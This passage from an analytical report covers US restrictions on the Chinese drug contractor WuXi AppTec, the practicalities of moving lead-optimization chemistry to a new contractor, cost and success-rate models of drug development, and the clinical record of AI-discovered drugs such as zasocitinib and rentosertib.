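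A company with Pentagon contracts also faces an earlier deadline. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from contracting directly with companies on the 1260H list. From 30 June 2027 the ban will also cover products and services that include a listed company's work anywhere in the supply chain. If the Pentagon relisted WuXi, some of WuXi's customers would have to act more than a year before BIOSECURE's bans began.

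### Whether to leave before the law requires it

A company could reasonably leave its Chinese contractor early. A drug program can last longer than the grace period, and a company may want a federal grant later even if it has none now. Joseph Damond, an industry expert who gave evidence for WuXi, said that a customer who expects to leave eventually has good reason to start at once. Competing contractors may also run out of capacity if many customers leave at the same time.

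A company that moves its work now could spend money to avoid a ban that never comes. A lead optimization project often ends within a few years, so work that starts now could finish before the bans begin. A privately funded company has little legal reason to move its analog work in 2026. It could instead sign shorter contracts, add a right to leave if the government names the contractor, and keep complete copies of its recipes and data.

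### Fear for confidential data

According to Stanciuc, the worry about sensitive data that Weil described to Bloomberg is understandable, because a contractor has to know a molecule's structure to make it. China's 2017 intelligence law also requires companies to help with state intelligence work, and a contractor might be unable to tell its customers that it had been asked to help.

Reuters reported in 2024 that US intelligence officials had told senators that WuXi passed a US client's intellectual property to the Chinese authorities without consent. This is the most serious public allegation against the company. WuXi said it knew of no unauthorized transfer. The officials' evidence is not public, so a drug company cannot judge how strong it is.

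WuXi has strong commercial reasons to protect its customers' secrets, since it sells no drugs of its own and depends on US customers for most of its revenue. It told customers that it had passed hundreds of customer audits that year without a critical finding. But audits are much better at finding poor records or unlocked cabinets than at finding secretly copied files.

BIOSECURE's data rules cover information about people's biology, not the structures of new molecules, so they offer little guidance here. A worried company can reduce the risk without leaving China entirely. It can keep its target secret and test the compounds elsewhere, or buy only the shared intermediates in China and have another laboratory add the last pieces. Moving everything to the United States protects more only if the new contractor keeps data more securely than the old one.

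### Dependence on China

Weil compares the loss of this chemistry to the loss of US solar panel and drone manufacturing to China. In both industries, Chinese companies gained skills and suppliers that were hard to rebuild elsewhere. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, similarly objects to American companies strengthening China's biotechnology industry while laboratories at home stand empty (Select Committee on the CCP, *New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains*, 2026). He was welcoming a Treasury proposal to restrict US investment in Chinese biotechnology, but the proposal exempts licensing deals (Liu, *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions*, 2026).

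Dependence on Chinese contractors is most dangerous in manufacturing, and Warp would not directly reduce that danger. In 2024 WuXi was making much of the active ingredient in Eli Lilly's obesity drug Zepbound, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon Names WuXi AppTec on Chinese Military List* (2026). If those shipments stopped, patients could run short within months, whereas losing shipments of analogs would slow research but not cause pharmacies to run out of a drug.

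Warp could still help preserve chemistry skills in the United States, which the country would need to expand production in a crisis. But if its laboratory succeeds by replacing chemists with robots, it will train fewer chemists. Chinese contractors are also building in the United States. WuXi has six US sites with about 450 employees and is finishing a $600 million plant in Delaware. The plant would keep working if shipping stopped, though it would still be Chinese-owned.

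Critics see the restrictions as protection for American companies. Pharma Manufacturing's *WuXi AppTec’s scarlet letter and the escalating US-China geopolitical conflict* attributes the June listing to WuXi's success as a competitor. China's Foreign Ministry accuses Washington of defining national security too broadly. In *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order*, Zhang (2026) quotes He Weiwen, a Chinese trade researcher, as saying the affair proves that Chinese contractors are irreplaceable in the US supply chain. If so, US dependence on them is also the best argument for building an alternative.

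China could retaliate against US restrictions. In October the United States banned imports from BGI and two affiliated companies over alleged forced labor, which BGI denies. China's Commerce Ministry promised "necessary measures" in response, according to *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations* (Tang, 2026). A company that leaves a Chinese contractor but still relies on Chinese building blocks would remain exposed to retaliation.

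### How to move a project

Drug companies in the industry group BIO warned in 2024 that replacing their manufacturing partners could take up to eight years. Damond told the court that a company that changes partners may have to validate its manufacturing again, transfer its testing methods and send more documents to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Greenberg Traurig estimates that transferring a biologic, a drug made in living cells, takes 12 to 24 months.

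These warnings mostly concern drugs in development or on the market. A lead optimization project is much easier to move because the FDA has not approved any factory or process for it. No published study appears to measure how long such a move takes, but a rough schedule is possible:

| Step | Assumed time | How the company knows it is finished |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on terms and secrecy with the new contractor | 4 weeks | Both sides have signed |
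| Send recipes, test data, intermediates and samples | 2 weeks | The new chemists have everything they need |
| Remake ten known compounds | 4 weeks | Purity and structure match the originals |
| Test 20 old compounds in the new assays | 3 weeks | The compounds rank in the same order as before |
| Make and test the first new batch | 5 weeks | The results are good enough to choose the next batch |

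The whole move takes 18 weeks, or 15 if the biologists start testing old samples while the chemists remake the known compounds.

Before it starts, the company should check that its contract entitles it to the full recipes, including failed attempts. A final report may list a reaction time of 15 hours but omit that the first three catalysts did not work. Without that information, the new chemists may repeat those failures at the company's expense.

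The assays need special care. If the new laboratory measures every compound as three times weaker than the old one did, the company can correct for the difference. If it does not notice, it may compare a new analog's result with an old measurement and wrongly conclude that its latest change made the molecule weaker. If the two laboratories rank the compounds differently, the company should find out why before it makes any more.

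A company can avoid losing most of the 18 weeks by keeping its old contractor working until the new one is ready. Remaking ten compounds by hand in the United States would cost $50,000, at the earlier estimate of $5,000 each. If a company that spends $1 million a month instead stopped its chemistry for the first 13 weeks, it would spend about $3 million while it waited.

The best time for a drug company to switch contractors is therefore before it chooses a development candidate. Easy switching helps Warp win customers, but it also makes it easier for them to leave for another contractor.

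### Whether companies have moved

Within ten days of the June listing, WuXi received many questions from customers, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. One US customer paused all its work and another put its joint projects on hold. Two ended or redirected programs, saying they needed to protect their government funding. Over the following weeks, a longstanding customer stopped using WuXi, and another began moving its work to a competitor even though WuXi's price and past performance were good. An online marketplace for research services also made WuXi's offers hard to buy.

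The customers acted two years before BIOSECURE's bans were likely to start. Akin's *BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law* (2025) predicted that business partners would quickly leave a company of concern, and the customers' timing supports that prediction. It also suggests that much of the harm from a blacklist can come from damage to a company's reputation.

These losses were small relative to WuXi's revenue, however. WuXi had to prove serious harm to win its case, yet the examples it gave added up to "millions of dollars" a year. Even $67 million would be only 1% of the $6.7 billion in annual revenue that the government cited in court. Some customers had only paused their work with WuXi and said they would wait for it to come off the list, so part of that work may return.

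WuXi's sales show no broad loss of customers. Its US revenue grew in 2025, and its total revenue rose by 38.6% in the first nine months of 2026. Some losses could be missing from those figures, because customers pay for work they ordered earlier and manufacturing has grown so fast. Discovery chemistry grew much more slowly, so some analog work may have moved elsewhere, but WuXi does not publish enough detail to tell. The customers who left in June and July probably went to established contractors, since Warp did not launch until October.

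## How much faster compound-making would speed up new medicines

If Warp halved the time its customers spend on lead optimization, a new drug would reach patients about a year sooner in a process that typically takes more than 13 years. The cost of an approved drug would also fall by 3% to 14%, depending on whether the work became cheaper as well as faster. A modest rise in the success rate of human trials could save a similar amount. The benefit to patients therefore depends heavily on whether making more analogs leads to better drugs or only makes drugs available sooner.

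### What each stage takes and costs

The standard model of drug development is a 2010 one by Steven Paul and colleagues at Eli Lilly, who combined the company's data with figures from 13 large drug companies. *Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D* (Kimmitt and Vieira, 2020) lists the model's success rates alongside those from other studies. Phase I trials mainly check safety, while phase II and the larger phase III trials test whether the drug works.

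| Stage | Projects that succeed | Projects per approved drug | Years | Cost per project | Cost per approved drug, including failures and capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding active compounds | 80% | 24.3 | 1.0 | $1 million | $94 million |
| Choosing a lead | 75% | 19.4 | 1.5 | $2.5 million | $166 million |
| **Lead optimization** | **85%** | **14.6** | **2.0** | **$10 million** | **$414 million** |
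| Animal safety studies | 69% | 12.4 | 1.0 | $5 million | $150 million |
| Phase I | 54% | 8.6 | 1.5 | $15 million | $273 million |
| Phase II | 34% | 4.6 | 2.5 | $40 million | $319 million |
| Phase III | 70% | 1.6 | 2.5 | $150 million | $314 million |
| Regulatory review | 91% | 1.1 | 1.5 | $40 million | $48 million |
| Total | 4% | | 13.5 | | $1,778 million |

Lead optimization takes 15% of the time but accounts for 23% of the cost, more than any other stage. A company has to optimize 14.6 leads to get one approved drug, which comes to $146 million at $10 million each. The model then adds 11% a year for what investors could have earned elsewhere. Since the middle of lead optimization comes ten years before approval, each dollar counts as $2.84 (1.11^10), and the $146 million becomes $414 million.

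Costs have risen since 2010. Roland and Baker, in *A New Look at R&D Productivity*, used much the same method on 14 large companies and found a median of $3.1 billion per approved drug for 2017–2021. The best companies spent around $2 billion and the worst more than $5 billion. If lead optimization still made up the same share of the total, it would cost about $720 million per approved drug. Newer studies do not show whether it does. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, published in 2024, combines all the work before human trials into a single stage, so it has no separate figure for lead optimization.

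The success rates have held up better. *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals* reports 8.5 phase I, 5.1 phase II and 1.8 phase III trials for each approved product, close to the 2010 figures. Other estimates of phase II success range from about 20% to nearly 58%, partly because researchers treat missing records differently, but most studies find that drugs are most likely to fail at this stage.

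### Halving lead optimization

Halving lead optimization from two years to one would shorten the whole process by 7%, from 13.5 years to 12.5. A project that entered that stage in January 2027 would reach approval around the start of 2037 instead of 2038.

If each project still cost $10 million, the company would save only $47 million per approved drug, by waiting one year less for a return on its early spending. If the cost of each project also halved, the saving would rise to $243 million.

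A higher success rate in phase II also saves money because a company needs fewer drugs for each approval. If the rate rises from 34% to 39%, the company has to put 4.0 drugs into phase II per approval instead of 4.6, and it needs fewer projects at every earlier stage.

| Change | Total years | Cost per approved drug | Saving | Approved drugs per 100 leads optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | $1,778 million | | 6.9 |
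| Lead optimization takes half the time | 12.5 | $1,731 million | 2.6% | 6.9 |
| Lead optimization takes half the time and money | 12.5 | $1,535 million | 13.7% | 6.9 |
| Phase II success rises from 34% to 39% | 13.5 | $1,597 million | 10.2% | 7.9 |
| Phase II success rises from 34% to 44% | 13.5 | $1,456 million | 18.1% | 8.9 |

Raising the phase II success rate by just over one percentage point would save as much as halving the time alone. A seven-point rise would match halving both time and cost. A faster laboratory would bring patients the same drugs a year earlier, while a five-point rise in phase II success would give them 15% more drugs from the same number of leads.

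Warp is unlikely to halve the whole stage by itself. In the 33-day design-make-test cycle described earlier, making the compounds takes 21 days. Halving that time would shorten the cycle by about a third and save roughly eight months over two years. A project that buys 1,000 analogs at $1,700 each spends $1.7 million of the $10 million on them, so halving their price would save about $35 million per approved drug, or 2%.

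Even much broader laboratory improvements would have a limited effect. The US health department, HHS, cites averages of 31 months for work before human trials and 95 months for the clinical phase, which accounts for 69% of research costs. Halving the time and cost of everything before human trials would save about 12% of the time and 16% of the cost.

Roland and Baker's examples also suggest that raising success rates can save more than shortening trials. One company could save $145 million per approved drug by shortening its trials by an average of two months. Another, with an unusually poor record in phase II, could save $1.3 billion by raising its success rate there to the median. They also compare two imaginary companies that each get 10% of their drugs through all three phases. One spends $2.9 billion per approval, while the other spends $3.5 billion because more of its drugs fail late,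 after expensive trials. Lead optimization could reduce these late failures if it weeded out bad molecules earlier.

The accounting leaves out the value of selling a drug sooner. Patents normally last 20 years from filing, and companies often file during lead optimization, so time saved after filing can mean extra months of sales without generic competition. For a drug that sells billions of dollars a year, those months could be worth far more than the $47 million saved on research.

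### Why better tests can matter more than more compounds

Making and testing many more compounds does little good if the tests poorly predict what will happen in patients. Scannell and Bosley (2016) tried to measure how much this matters in *When Quality Beats Quantity*. They define a test's predictive validity as the correlation between how it ranks compounds and how a more definitive measure, such as success in human trials, would rank them. A correlation of 1 means the rankings match perfectly, and 0 means the test is useless.

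In their model, every compound has a test score and a true quality, both of which follow a bell curve. A company tests many compounds and pursues only those with the highest scores. Testing ten times as many lets it be ten times as choosy. Suppose that 1% of all compounds would make good drugs. The model then gives these chances that a compound the company picks is one of them:

| Correlation between test and human results | Company picks the best 1 in 1,000 | Company picks the best 1 in 10,000 |
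|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 34% |
| 0.8 | 72% | 91% |

With a correlation of 0.4, testing ten times as many compounds raises the chance of a good pick from 14% to 21%. A better test, with a correlation of 0.5, raises the chance to 23% without testing more compounds. Scannell and Bosley found the same pattern across much of the range they studied. They add that many drug researchers would consider a difference of 0.1 too small to notice.

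The table also shows that extra compounds are nearly worthless with a very poor test but valuable with a good one, so a laboratory like Warp's would help most where good tests exist. Laboratory tests can be fairly good at predicting whether a compound will dissolve or break down quickly in the liver. They are much worse at predicting whether blocking a particular protein will help someone with Alzheimer's disease, and if that protein is the wrong target, none of the analogs Warp makes will work.

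### What happened in the 1990s

Drug companies have already tried making and testing far more compounds. During the 1980s and 1990s, combinatorial chemistry, which joins chemical building blocks in many combinations, let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules in a year. Automated screening then cut the cost of testing compounds against a protein to about a tenth of its mid-1990s level.

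Drug approvals did not rise with output. Petsko wrote in *When failure should be the option* (2010) that the number of new medicines approved each year had been essentially flat for more than two decades. Between 1950 and 2010, the inflation-adjusted research cost per approved drug doubled about every nine years. Scannell and Bosley suspect that drug companies had used up many of their best tests. A test that predicts human results well soon leads to good medicines, which leave less reason to keep working on that disease. The remaining diseases tend to have worse tests, and even a small fall in average test quality could cancel a huge gain in output.

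That explanation is plausible but hard to prove, because nobody knows the correlation for most tests. Regulators also became stricter over the same period, and new drugs had to compete with good older ones. Without the extra compounds, costs might have risen even faster.

Warp's plan also differs from the 1990s approach, in which much of the effort went into huge general collections that companies screened in the hope of finding a lead. Warp's customers already have a lead and will choose analogs to fix known problems with it. They should therefore learn more from each compound, though it still has to pass tests that may predict human results badly.

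Some large companies later improved their results by running fewer, better projects. AstraZeneca began checking more strictly whether each project had the right target, the right patients and a safe enough molecule. The share of its candidates that got through phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. Lilly's phase III success rate rose from 17% to 78% after it switched to fewer candidates of higher quality. Roland and Baker, who report both cases, picked companies that had recovered from unusually bad periods, so some of the improvement was probably a return to normal. Still, these results came from changes in which drugs the companies pursued, and faster chemistry alone would not have produced them.

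### What more analogs could still achieve

The best argument for making more analogs is that a drug has to be good in many ways at once. Scannell and Bosley found that adding a test of something the other tests don't measure improves the choice of compounds but requires testing many more of them, because few score well on every test.

Suppose 30% of analogs are strong enough, 30% dissolve well enough, 30% last long enough in the liver and 30% do not affect related proteins. If these properties are unrelated, only 0.81% of analogs pass all four tests, so a company needs about 123 analogs, on average, to find one. If it adds a heart-safety test that 30% also pass, it needs about 412. At the costs estimated earlier, 412 analogs would cost about $2.1 million from US chemists working by hand and $325,000 from a busy robotic laboratory. A company that can afford only 200 analogs has a 39% chance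 of finding one that passes all five tests, compared with 91% for a company that can afford 1,000.

Cheaper analogs could therefore give customers safer molecules and make it affordable to work on some difficult targets. They would help most when the company has good reason to believe that acting on the target would treat the disease but cannot find a molecule that is potent, selective and safe enough.

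But the 85% success rate in the 2010 model suggests that companies rarely abandon a project during lead optimization. Raising that rate to 90% would save only $37 million per approved drug, about a fifth of what the same five-point rise would save in phase II. To bring larger savings, extra analogs have to lead to drugs that do better in people, not just to more molecules that pass laboratory tests.

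Small companies may benefit more than these averages suggest. In *Insights into early stage of antibiotic development in small- and medium-sized enterprises*, six of eight companies that had not finished lead optimization expected it to cost €1–5 million. Most of those already doing it expected it to take one to two years, but two of the four companies that had finished took two to four years.

If Warp halved the whole cost of a project, a company with money for one could try two. At the model's average success rates, its chance of at least one approved drug would rise from about 7% to 13%, assuming the projects were independent and someone paid for the trials. Even half that saving would help a company whose first lead might fail.

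### How drugs designed with AI have fared

AI has already helped chemists choose which molecules to make, so the record of AI-discovered drugs in human trials is some evidence of what better design can do. Kahn (2026) wrote in May, in *Perceptic, a startup automating drug discovery end-to-end for Big Pharma*, that no AI-discovered drug had completed human trials and won approval. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), the FDA had still not fully approved one by mid-November but was reviewing one whose trials had succeeded.

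That drug is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis that Nimbus Therapeutics discovered and Takeda is developing. It blocks TYK2, a protein involved in inflammation. In two phase III trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on a placebo. Takeda also tested it against Sotyktu, an approved drug that blocks the same protein. Pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that skin cleared completely in 35% of patients on zasocitinib and 14% of those on Sotyktu. The FDA should decide by mid-March 2027 whether to approve zasocitinib.

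How much credit AI deserves is less clear. Nimbus used machine learning with physics-based simulation to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Its head of research, Peter Tummino, does not want to call zasocitinib the first approved AI drug, even if the FDA approves it.

Zasocitinib's results are encouraging for lead optimization. Zasocitinib and Sotyktu both block TYK2, so much of the difference in their results probably comes from the molecules and their doses. A better molecule can clearly help patients when the target is a good one. Sotyktu had already shown that blocking TYK2 works in people, which is far better evidence than most projects have.

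Rentosertib is a more ambitious test of AI because Insilico Medicine used generative AI to choose both the molecule and its target, a protein called TNIK. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. In a 12-week phase IIa trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 milliliters on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 milliliters on a placebo. The placebo group and the three groups on different dosing schedules each had about 18 patients, so the size of the benefit is still very uncertain.

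Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received rentosertib in a phase III trial. Under the plan reported by AIAIAI.FYI, about 320 patients at 47 centers in China will take either the drug or a placebo for a year. The main results are due around October 2029. A good result would be much stronger evidence that AI can find useful new targets as well as good molecules.

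Generate Biomedicines has also reached phase III with GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma that it says it optimized with AI. Two trials will each enroll 786 people, and the main results should arrive in late 2028 or early 2029. GB-0895 is less relevant to Warp's business because antibodies are made by living cells rather than by chemists.

Other AI drugs have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify VRG50635 for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug did not get beyond an early trial. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that AI drugs have tended to do better than others in phase I but may lose that advantage later. In a 2024 review of a small number of trials, Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80–90% of AI drugs succeeded in phase I but only about 40% in phase II, which is close to the industry's usual phase II rate. So far, AI seems to be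 better at designing molecules that people can safely take than at predicting which ones will treat a disease.
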